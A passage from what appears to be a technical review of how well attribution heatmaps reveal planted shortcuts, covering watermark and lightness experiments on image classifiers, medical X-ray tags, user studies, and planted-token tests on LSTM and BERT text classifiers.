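| Gradient SHAP | 68 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| LRP-ε | 70 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| LRP-αβ | 67 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Deconvolution | 61 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

(All columns compare confounded with balanced networks. The last two are approximate, because they come from rounded figures.)

The researchers fitted one statistical model for the watermark and another for the training set, so neither could test whether the watermark's effect depended on the training set. The averages suggest that it did. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark raised the relative importance of its area by 1.0 in confounded networks and 0.7 in balanced ones. With Integrated Gradients, the increases were 0.74 and 0.65. A model with an interaction term would have measured this difference, which matters most for detecting a shortcut.

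To see how useful an effect of this size would be, suppose we draw one watermarked picture for a confounded network and another for a balanced network, and guess that the higher score belongs to the confounded one. If the scores are normally distributed, we would be right about 69 percent of the time with Integrated Gradients and 75 percent with LRP-αβ, compared with 50 percent by chance.

In practice the guess would probably be worse, because the published scores are averages over five networks and scores from a single network are likely to be noisier. Most users also have only one network and no balanced network to compare it with. The methods are therefore weak at this task, as the paper claims, but not as weak as the figures of 2 or 3 percent suggest.

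### Why a black baseline favours bright pixels

Much of the watermark's high score follows from the arithmetic of the methods. Integrated Gradients gives pixel i the score

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average gradient for pixel i along the path from b to x)

where b is the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into the same two factors. Only the gradient depends on the network. With a black baseline, b_i is 0 and the other factor is simply the pixel's brightness. If two pixels have the same average gradient, one with a brightness of 0.9 scores nine times as high as one with 0.1, and a black pixel scores 0 whatever the network does with it.

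This has caused problems in practice. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin cancer because a dark lesion would get almost no attribution, even though dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) found that the maps mostly failed to highlight dark objects in ordinary photographs.

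Gradient SHAP has the same brightness factor. LRP-ε very nearly does too, because a ReLU network behaves like a linear model for small changes around any one picture, apart from constant terms, and on a linear model the basic form of LRP equals weight times input. Three of the five methods therefore multiply by brightness, exactly or nearly, so their similar results are less convincing than agreement between three unrelated methods would be. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel values. LRP-αβ uses them, but it divides by separate totals for positive and negative contributions, so brightening a pixel doesn't raise that pixel's score in the same simple way.

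With g = 0.2, the watermark turns a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 into one of 0.9. This raises the pixel's score by 80 percent in all three kinds of network, even if the network's gradient stays the same. The average gradients must also have been larger in the watermark. If gradients were equally large everywhere, Integrated Gradients would give the watermark a relative importance of 1.40, the same as the raw image does, but the actual values were between 1.68 and 2.38.

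The score correctly measures how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the network's output for this picture and its output for a black one. A bright pixel differs more from black, so it can contribute more. But few people who look at a heatmap have this comparison in mind. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, recommends a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, and a black picture does not do that for a network that can use darkness as evidence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting with built-in assumptions.

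Using a different single colour as the baseline would only move the problem to that colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline makes pixels of its own colour appear unimportant, and proposes averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset instead.

### The inverted-colour test

Clark and colleagues trained new networks for the test with inverted pixel values. These networks had almost the same AUCs as the earlier ones. The confounded networks again scored 0.92 on confounded data and 0.78 on balanced data, so they relied on the watermark about as much as before.

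In the inverted encoding, where 0 stands for white, a pixel has the value 1 − x. The watermark formula gives 1 − x′ = g(1 − x), so adding the watermark multiplies the pixel's value by g, leaving 20 to 40 percent of it. Methods that multiply by the input should now give the watermark a lower score.

Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε scored the watermark's area lower with the watermark than without it in all three kinds of network. Integrated Gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible change in the clean ones. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution still scored the area higher with the watermark, as the edge filter did.

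This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Researchers already knew such reversals were possible in principle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists sensitivity to input changes that don't affect the model as a known weakness of some attribution methods. Here, the arbitrary choice of which end of the scale to call 0 determined whether a shortcut the network relied on appeared bright or dark in the map.

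Part of the reversal, however, comes from taking absolute values. In a linear model where one pixel has a weight of 2 for "dog", reversing the encoding changes the weight to −2 and adds a constant that doesn't affect the attribution.

| Encoding | Score without watermark (x = 0.5) | Score with watermark (x′ = 0.9) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is bright | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | +0.8 |
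| 1 is dark | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −2 × 0.1 = −0.2 | +0.8 |

The absolute score rises from 1.0 to 1.8 in one encoding and falls from 1.0 to 0.2 in the other. The signed score rises by 0.8 in both, which is how much the watermark raises the output. Subtracting the signed maps of a test pair therefore removes the effect of the encoding in this model.

Deep networks are not linear, but something similar holds for Integrated Gradients because it is a complete method. When the watermark is added, the sum of all the signed scores must change by as much as the output does. In the confounded networks, the output for "dog" rose by about as much as dogs and cats differ on average, while in the balanced networks it seems to have changed little on average. The signed totals must therefore have differed between the two kinds of network, even though the absolute scores hardly did. The difference may not fall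 inside the watermark's area, since the watermark may change how the network responds to other parts of the picture. Checking where it falls is easy and doesn't require training another network.

The paper's finding still applies to people who look at heatmaps of absolute values, because these contain the same information as the researchers' score.

### The lightness experiment

A watermark has sharp edges as well as bright pixels. In their second experiment, Clark and colleagues used a feature without edges of its own. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large labelled collection, and separated each pixel's colour into hue, lightness and saturation. The networks received these as separate channels.

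The researchers then adjusted the lightness values of each picture to follow one of three distributions, with averages of 1/3 (dark), 1/2 (normal) and 2/3 (bright). In the confounded set, half of the animals were dark and half of the vehicles were bright. In the balanced set, a quarter of each class was dark and a quarter bright. All other pictures, including the whole clean set, had normal lightness.

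In the confounded set, a dark picture always shows an animal and a bright one always shows a vehicle, while normal lightness gives no information about the class. A classifier that uses only lightness can therefore reach 75 percent accuracy. The mutual information between lightness and the class is 0.5 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for the 80/20 watermark.

The networks relied heavily on lightness. The AUC of the confounded networks was 0.97 on confounded pictures, 0.87 on clean ones and only 0.64 on balanced ones. We would get almost exactly these figures from a network that ranked each pair of one animal and one vehicle by lightness when it differed and by content only when it didn't. In the confounded set, lightness is the same in a quarter of the pairs and ranks the rest correctly, so the AUC would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.97. In the balanced set, lightness ranks 5 of every 16 pairs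 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and is the same in the other 6, so the AUC would be 5/16 + 6/16 × 0.87 = 0.64.

To score the maps, the researchers divided the absolute attribution to the lightness channel by the average across the three channels. The score is 1 if all channels get the same amount and 3 if lightness gets everything. For four of the five methods, bright pictures scored higher than normal ones and dark pictures scored lower, whichever set the networks had been trained on. The raw pixel values show the same pattern. If the scores reflected informativeness, both bright and dark pictures should have scored higher in the confounded set, where darkness was just as informative as brightness.

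Deconvolution was the exception. Its scores didn't noticeably depend on lightness in the balanced and clean networks. In the confounded networks, both dark and bright pictures scored slightly higher than normal ones, as they should for a method that follows informativeness. Training also affected the other methods somewhat, since the gap between their scores for dark and bright pictures was wider in the confounded networks, especially for LRP-αβ.

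The shortcut almost completely overrides the content of the picture, but this score is badly suited to finding it. All the networks presumably need the lightness channel to recognise shapes, so the channel can deserve a large share of the attribution in every network. That leaves little room for an increase, so a small one is weak evidence that the maps barely reflect the shortcut.

Taking absolute values can also hide a feature that covers the whole picture. Suppose the gradients for a picture's 50,176 lightness values are random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and learning the shortcut adds 0.05 to each. If every pixel becomes brighter by 1/6, the random part typically changes the output by about 37, because most of it cancels, and the added part changes it by 418. Yet the average absolute gradient rises by only about 0.1 percent. A network can therefore depend almost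 entirely on overall lightness while the total absolute attribution hardly changes, although the signed sum would reveal the shortcut.

The zero baseline is also odd in this colour system, since a hue of 0 is red. Integrated Gradients gives a pure red pixel no attribution for its hue, even if the network recognises fire engines by their colour. Hue is circular, so a red pixel just on the other side of 0 has a value close to 1 and may get a lot of attribution.

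### Whether salience is the right explanation

Clark and colleagues describe the attributions as dominated by properties of the test images and largely independent of the model. This is a stronger claim than saying that the scores reveal little about shortcuts. The clean networks are important to it because they could not have learned anything about watermarks.

However, the watermark did change what these networks predicted. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half of the pictures had the watermark, and the results of the balanced networks suggest that little of this fall came from the watermark hiding parts of the animals. The AUC fell further, to 0.85, on the confounded set, where most of the watermarks are on dogs. If the watermark had only added noise, the two falls should have been about equal, so it probably pushed the output towards "cat" on average.

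A high score for the watermark in the clean networks can therefore be correct under the faithfulness standard, even though the watermark carried no information about the class. The researchers judge the methods by informativeness, which is reasonable if people use the maps to find shortcuts. But an engineer investigating why the network's performance dropped after a photographer started adding watermarks would be right to take the map seriously.

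The balanced networks are harder to judge. The watermark hardly affected their performance, but they may have had to process it to discount it, in which case its pixels can make large contributions that cancel in the output. To separate this from salience, an experimenter could measure how much each network's output changes between the two pictures of each test pair, then check whether the watermark scores higher where the change is larger. If it scores high even where neither the output nor the network's internal activity responds to it, salience is the better explanation. The published experiment doesn't include this comparison. The inverted-colour test avoids the difficulty because it changes the scores while reliance stays about the same, but it supports the role of brightness for only three of the five methods.

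Another limitation is that the researchers controlled the watermark and the lightness but not the animals and vehicles. They concede that the animals may score at least as high as the watermark in some pictures. They give three reasons for this choice. Real photographs have no complete list of informative features, earlier experiments with full control had already found that attribution methods highlight uninformative features, and a watermark on real photographs allowed a direct comparison with the horse photographs of 2019. They also argue that a watermark with two to three times the average attribution would seem relevant to a user whatever the animal scored.

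The comparison with 2019 doesn't entirely support the salience explanation. The copyright tag was salient too, but it stood out only in the map of the classifier that relied on it. This suggests that a salient mark doesn't stand out in every network's map, but the two classifiers differed in too many ways for the comparison to refute the explanation.

Within each experiment, all the networks also had the same small architecture, and the researchers kept each method's default settings. They argue that users rarely know the right answer and so can't tune a method to find it. They chose a standard architecture to stay comparable with earlier studies, and argue that better results with another one would be of little use without a theory of when to expect them. Both arguments fairly describe how people use these methods, but they don't establish that a larger network, or a baseline drawn from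 the dataset, would give the same result.

The experiments also did not include Grad-CAM, which tracked the measured reliance on pasted objects well in Yang and Kim's benchmark. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested whether Grad-CAM acts as an edge detector on photographs of hands. After the researchers replaced the learned weights with random ones, the maps lost their sharp focus without shifting to the outline of the hand. This is mild evidence that Grad-CAM depends less on edges, but a comparison with a random network is easier to pass than one between confounded and balanced networks.

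Slides from March 2026 for a talk on *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) list the paper on watermarks and lightness as under review at *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the experiments or published a reply so far. The code is public, so other researchers could keep the signs of the scores, replace the black baseline, and fit the missing interaction, treating each network as a separate data point.

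## Testing detection when the user does not know what was planted

An attribution method can highlight a known watermark perfectly and still fail to alert a user who does not know to look for it. The experimenter who planted the watermark knows where it should appear in the map. A user checking a finished model for unknown shortcuts has to come across a picture that contains one, notice that the map highlights it, and realise that a sound model would not need it. Even then, the map is little help in identifying a flawed model if maps of sound models look just as suspicious.

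### Four combinations of model and picture

A full test needs reliant models, which use the planted feature, and normal models, which use it little or not at all. It also needs marked pictures, which contain the feature, and unmarked ones.

| | Marked picture | Unmarked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model | The map should highlight the feature | The map can't highlight the feature, so the user needs another clue |
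| Normal model | Highlighting the feature is a false alarm | An ordinary map, for comparison |

If the planted feature is rare, users may see only pictures without it. If a share p of the pictures contain the feature, the chance that n random pictures include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, a user has to look at 14 pictures when p is 20 percent and 149 when p is 2 percent.

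*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example of a model that relies on a planted feature but is tested on a picture without it. The researchers added a red patch to training pictures of sheep, and the model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the test picture had no patch. The researchers found it by tracing the prediction back to the pixels of an influential training picture, where the patch stood out. They had a reason to investigate because the prediction was wrong, but a user who sees only correct predictions would not.

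### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested all four combinations on hand radiographs in five age groups, knee radiographs in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they gave one class a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They sorted the trained models by their spurious scores, then computed maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

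Their four measures all use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare two maps, and two of the measures use the ideal map described earlier.

| Measure | First map | Second map | Desired similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Reliant model, marked picture | Ideal map | High |
| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model, marked picture | Ideal map | Low |
| False alarm | Normal model, marked picture | Reliant model, marked picture | Low |
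| Cause for concern | Reliant model, unmarked picture | Normal model, unmarked picture | Low |

The next table gives the similarity to the ideal map for the hospital tag. The first number in each cell is for reliant models and the second for normal ones.

| Method | Hand | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
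| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On hand radiographs, the reliant models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but the normal models scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On dog breeds, the gradient maps were closer to the ideal for models that did not use the tag than for models that did. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for reliant models on all three datasets, but it also had the highest scores for normal models. A benchmark that tested only reliant models would have ranked it first.

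The results for stripes were similar. For blur, the reliant models scored only 0.13 to 0.35, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that all the methods struggle with it. However, a table in the paper's appendix lists values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand radiographs, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce maps. One of them, TCAV, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they tested for these features by name. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint, its scores did not reveal a problem. A program that finds concepts automatically by segmenting images might remove the need to guess what to test for, but it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples they tried.

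The other kind ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. When the model relied on the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training pictures for a marked test picture contained that feature. But the share of top-ranked pictures from the same class as the test picture also rose. That share is a common quality score for these rankings, so someone who looked only at it would have trusted the faulty model more.

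### Whether image similarity is a fair measure

Adebayo and colleagues take the normal models' scores as a sign that the methods highlight the tag even when the model ignores it. That may be true, and it would fit Clark and colleagues' finding that attribution follows visual salience. But an SSIM of 0.5 doesn't establish it, because even a blank map can score well against the mostly empty ideal map for a tag. Measuring the share of attribution that falls on the tag would have tested this directly. The ideal map for blur covers the whole background, so the tag and blur scores are hard to compare.

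The cause-for-concern measure is even harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. So the maps of reliant and normal models differed considerably even on unmarked pictures, which should count in the methods' favour. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods don't indicate an unknown tag. They may be right, because two normal models with different starting weights might differ just as much. Measuring the similarity between pairs of normal models would settle this, and the researchers could have done so because they trained five models per condition.

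A synthetic test in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) shows the same weakness. The researchers made ideal maps by hand, added noise to some of them, and replaced others with pure noise. The known-signal score was 1.00 for the ideal maps, 0.97 for the noisy ones and 0.965 for pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had measured a similarity of less than 0.001 between two random images. The discrepancy probably comes from how each team scaled the maps, since SSIM treats very faint noise as an empty image. A threshold for "high similarity" from one experiment therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

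### The study with 200 participants

Similarity scores don't measure what people would do with the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. The 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts beforehand. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

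| Shown | Not told, normal model | Not told, reliant model | Told, normal model | Told, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Uninformed participants gave the reliant model a median rating of 3 with each of the three explanations, compared with 4 in the control condition. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, none of the explanations led them to reject the model conclusively. Even among informed participants, only those with TCAV did so.

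The ratings are a little more encouraging than this conclusion. Uninformed participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the reliant model one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The influential training pictures lowered both ratings, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Without ratings of the normal models, this general caution could have been mistaken for detection of the reliant model.

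A median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, though, and a recommendation combines judgements about whether the model has a fault and whether the fault matters. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experienced engineers might do better, but the study does not report their ratings separately in its main results.

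### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain information that people fail to notice. To find out, they replaced the user with a classifier that guesses from a single explanation whether the model behind it is reliant. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train 100 reliant and 100 normal models for each planted feature.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
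3. Generate explanations from the other 30 models of each kind, using new pictures, and measure the classifier's accuracy.

This accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50 percent is chance. The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from reliant models, the uncertainty about the model is one bit. The average loss of the best possible classifier, measured in bits, is

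loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It equals the mutual information between the explanation and the kind of model, the same quantity that measured how much a watermark reveals about the class. In practice, the trained classifiers were rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

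Unlike SSIM, the score applies to all of maps, concepts and training pictures, and it can identify useless explanations. In the synthetic test, the ideal maps scored 82 percent, the noisy maps 70 percent and pure noise 51 percent.

To test real explanations, Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and added a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise to the pictures. Integrated Gradients scored 72 to 83 percent on dSprites and 99 to 100 percent on 3dshapes. Influential training pictures scored higher than Integrated Gradients on dSprites (80 to 89 percent) but lower on 3dshapes (68 to 87 percent). Concept extraction scored 57 to 74 percent overall. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the explanations often contain substantial information about shortcuts, but in a form that people frequently can't see.

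The results for the stripe, broken down by type of picture, suggest a more cautious conclusion.

| Picture | Ideal map, dSprites | Integrated Gradients, dSprites | Integrated Gradients, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's class, marked | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Stripe's class, unmarked | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| Other class, marked | 90% | 87% | 99% |
| Other class, unmarked | 49% | 69% | 100% |

In the last row, the ideal maps are useless by design, because both kinds of model use the shape. Integrated Gradients did better than the ideal maps there, so the classifier must have used something other than a highlighted stripe. Perhaps reliant models learned less about the shapes, which made their maps fainter or less regular. A user who doesn't know what normal models' maps usually look like could not use such a difference.

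The paper also describes the normal models' training data as a clean dataset. If that data contained no stripes, the classifier may have learned to detect whether a model was trained on images with stripes, not whether it relies on them. In the 2026 watermark experiment, exposure affected the maps more than reliance did. Training the normal models on a balanced set would rule out this explanation.

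Most importantly, the classifier is far better prepared than any user, because it learns from labelled maps of 140 models, half of which rely on the feature it has to detect. A fairer test of an unknown shortcut would train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on noise. The current score measures whether the information is present, which is necessary but not sufficient for detection. The results are compatible with the user study, in which people failed to find the shortcut.

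### Planted tags on chest X-rays

Radiographs suit this test because hospital tags occur on real ones. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in images from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. In both the training and test sets, they added a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted occlusion to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the positive cases and left the negative cases unchanged. As the added feature became more common, the AUC rose almost to 1, so a user judging the models by test results would have preferred the faulty ones.

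Their main score, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the planted pixels in the top 10 percent of the map. A random map gets 0.1, and the score cannot reach 1 if the feature covers more than a tenth of the picture. They also used cross-correlation to measure how similar a picture's maps were with and without the feature.

SHAP did best among the five methods applied to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. It was very good at finding tags but had trouble with the thin lines, perhaps because it scored whole segments of the image. Attri-Net, a network that builds its predictions from its own attribution maps, gave the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the feature, which is consistent with its high false-alarm scores on hand radiographs.

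Sun and colleagues scored only pictures in which adding the feature reversed the prediction. This makes sense for models that rely on the feature, but it is a problem at 0 percent, where they expect a good method to ignore it. The feature changed the prediction in those pictures too, so highlighting it would be correct under the faithfulness standard. A fairer false-alarm test would use pictures where adding the feature hardly changes the normal model's output.

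The researchers conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that these methods highlight a known feature in images where it was planted. It did not test whether users could discover the feature themselves, and the researchers call for tests with people.

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same network, offers a way to look for a planted feature without having to choose the right X-ray. For each disease, the network learns which changes would make an X-ray look free of it. It also learns an average map for all the positive cases, which developers can inspect. The researchers put the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the positive heart cases. The text was legible in the average map, and 74.7 percent of its pixels were among the top tenth. It also appeared faintly in the map for edema (fluid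 in the lungs), although they had not planted it for that disease. They suggest this happened because the two diseases are correlated.

This result is promising for detecting unknown shortcuts, because someone who did not know about the tag could read it in the map. But the result depends on the tag always being in the same place. Tags in random positions would blur together in the average, and a change in scanner noise would not form a recognizable shape.

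The researchers then trained the network with a penalty for attribution outside the centre of the image, and confounder sensitivity fell to 0.002. They interpret this as the network relying less on the tag. However, the penalty directly trains the network to leave the tag out of the map. The part of the network that produces the map still receives the whole X-ray, so it could respond to the tag by changing values in the centre. Comparing the predictions with and without the tag would show whether it does.

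Two more recent medical studies looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. Sourget and colleagues found that SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers when a network diagnosed an enlarged heart. A doctor can recognise that shortcut at once, because a pacemaker often accompanies heart disease but doesn't cause an enlarged heart. The researchers warn that maps of single images may miss global shortcuts such as scanner noise.

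*RoentMod* reverses the usual order by testing how models' predictions change before using attribution maps. It adds synthetic signs of disease to normal chest X-rays, removes the images that a reader study found unrealistic, and measures how each model's predictions change. It then uses attribution maps to find which regions drive the predictions. The evidence of reliance therefore doesn't depend on whether someone notices a bright spot in a map.

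### Designing a blinded test

A blinded test needs at least two randomly assigned groups. The informed group learns which feature to look for. The uninformed group gets the same task, such as deciding whether a model is ready for use, but no hint that anyone planted a shortcut. Instructions can easily give such a hint. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explains shortcuts to participants with the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow, then asks them to mark irrelevant concepts. That is reasonable for a study of how well people can repair a model, but it doesn't test whether they would have suspected a problem unprompted.

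A third group could be told that some models have shortcuts, but not which ones. This is probably closest to a professional auditor's situation. Participants who find one planted tag will look for others, so each uninformed participant should judge only one reliant model, or the researchers should analyse each participant's first judgement separately.

Participants should see a random selection of pictures, with marked ones as common as they would be in practice. If the experimenter picks out ten marked pictures for them, they skip the hardest part of the task, which is finding those pictures. A separate group can receive only marked pictures, to test whether a failure comes from the selection or from the maps. If users would normally sort many maps by computer first, the test should include that step. One option is SpRAy, the clustering method from the horse photograph study, which *Reproducibility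 study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also groups maps to find recurring patterns, for cases where the shortcuts are unknown and vary between pictures.

What participants are asked also matters. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps from three models in random order, without knowing which model each map came from. The blinding was good, but the students rated only whether the map gave sufficient information and whether they trusted the classification. A clear map of a model that relies on the planted feature could score highly on both, even though a user who trusts that model has been misled. A detection test should ask participants whether the model has a fault and what they think it is, and only answers that name the planted feature should count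 as discoveries.

Two control conditions are useful. One shows participants only the model's predictions, as in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The other shows a map made without access to the model, because any heatmap may make people look more carefully. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study with 1,150 online participants that used both. People shown the uninformative maps, which highlighted visually conspicuous regions, were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people shown no explanation.

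In a watermark experiment, an edge filter might help people find a conspicuous watermark whether or not the model relies on it, because the watermark would stand out in the filter's output. If the attribution method does no better than the filter at helping people tell reliant models from normal ones, its maps are only drawing attention to conspicuous marks.

The main result should be both how often participants report the planted feature as a fault in models that rely on it and how often they do so in normal models. Suppose one model in ten is reliant, and participants flag 80 percent of reliant models and 40 percent of normal ones. Out of 100 models, they would flag 8 reliant and 36 normal ones, so only 18 percent of their warnings would be right. If they flagged only 5 percent of the normal models, 64 percent of their warnings would be right.

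Small groups give imprecise estimates of these rates. With 30 people per condition, as in the *Sparks of Explainability* study, and one judgement each, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 25 percentage points when the rates are near 50 percent. With 200 people per condition, it is about 10 points. As with attribution scores, the experimenter should also use several reliant and several normal models.

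## Planting shortcuts in text and in language models

A planted word can break a sentence's grammar or change the meaning of the words around it, whereas a watermark leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. Most language models have also learned from huge amounts of text before task training, so they may already associate the word with one of the labels. The shortcut may also be a combination of words in a certain order. For example, "3 out of 10" reveals a film review's verdict, but "3" alone does not.

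A missing shortcut is also harder to highlight in text than in an image. An attribution map can highlight the empty place where a photograph's watermark would have been, but a review without the planted word has no corresponding place to highlight.

Attribution methods also require extra choices when applied to text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding. The gradient has one value for each of these numbers, so the experimenter has to decide how to combine the values into one score per token. Methods with a baseline need a stand-in for a missing word, such as an embedding of zeros or a model's special token for masked words.

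### A protocol for planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure in six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Copy a random sample of the original texts, insert the shortcut tokens, and give each copy the label that the shortcut indicates. Add the copies to the training data, and make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
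3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test texts.
4. Check that the first model classifies nearly all the planted test texts correctly and that the second performs at chance.
5. Rank the tokens of each planted test text by their attribution scores.
6. Compare the top of the ranking with the planted tokens.

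They tested three types of shortcut:

- Single token: one marker indicates class 0 and another indicates class 1.
- Token in context: the markers count only if a third token, the context token, is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both markers are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The markers were tokens that did not occur in the original texts. The planted copies made the datasets 20 percent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also added one of the tokens to some original texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not reveal the label.

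The label of a planted copy is unrelated to its original content, so this is label reassignment with completely random labels, applied to a sixth of the training data. The models still learned the real task from the other five sixths, and their accuracy on the original test texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points.

Bastings and colleagues used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. Every model trained on mixed data was at least 99.7 percent accurate on the planted test sets, while the models trained on the original data were 50 percent accurate.

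This is strong evidence that the models used the planted tokens, but it doesn't show that they used both tokens of a pair. Every text in the token-in-context test set contains the context token, so a model that used only the marker would also be right every time. To rule this out, the experimenter can remove the context token and check whether the model goes back to relying on the text's content.

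### How the rankings changed

The main score is precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens. A second score is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

The table gives precision on the longer film reviews, which have about 200 tokens each. The three numbers in each cell are for a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair.

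| Method | LSTM (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 100 / 50 / 52 | 99 / 87 / 96 |
| Gradient, mean | 25 / 27 / 20 | 41 / 38 / 41 |
| Gradient times input | 100 / 35 / 81 | 59 / 35 / 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 / 71 / 79 | 99 / 62 / 61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100 / 66 / 80 | 99 / 77 / 71 |

(For Integrated Gradients, the baseline is the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.)

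A test with single tokens would have given almost perfect scores to four of the five methods on the LSTM. With two tokens, their precision fell to between 35 and 81 percent. The best method also depended on the model. The L2 norm of the gradient was clearly best on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of each pair. The LSTM may have used only one token of each pair in the token-in-context task, in which case 50 percent precision could be the right result.

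The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so positive and negative values don't cancel as they do in the mean. On BERT, this choice changed the precision by about 50 points.

The precision of Integrated Gradients also depended on the baseline. On BERT, it fell from 99 to 59 percent for single tokens when zeros replaced the mask token. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

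A method with high precision can still be hard to use in practice. In the token-in-context task on BERT, LIME found 77 percent of the shortcut tokens, but a reader would have had to go through 97 tokens on average to find both.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. But all their results come from a single training run, which is a concern because Zhou and colleagues' eleven attention models differed greatly from one another. Bastings and colleagues also did not test for false alarms. Their markers are strange tokens in ordinary sentences, so a method that highlighted anything strange would also score well. Testing for this would require an equally strange token that does not predict the label.

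### Gendered words in otherwise identical sentences

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) avoids strange tokens by changing existing words. The dataset creators took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. A model then has to identify the version. In one dataset, they changed only the words that refer to the sentence's subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the other, they changed all gendered words, so "Aunt" also becomes "Uncle".

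All other words are equally common in every class, so the model can't have learned from these sentences to associate kitchens with women. If a map highlights "kitchen" in a female sentence, the model may have learned the association in pretraining, since BERT's training texts contain many like it.

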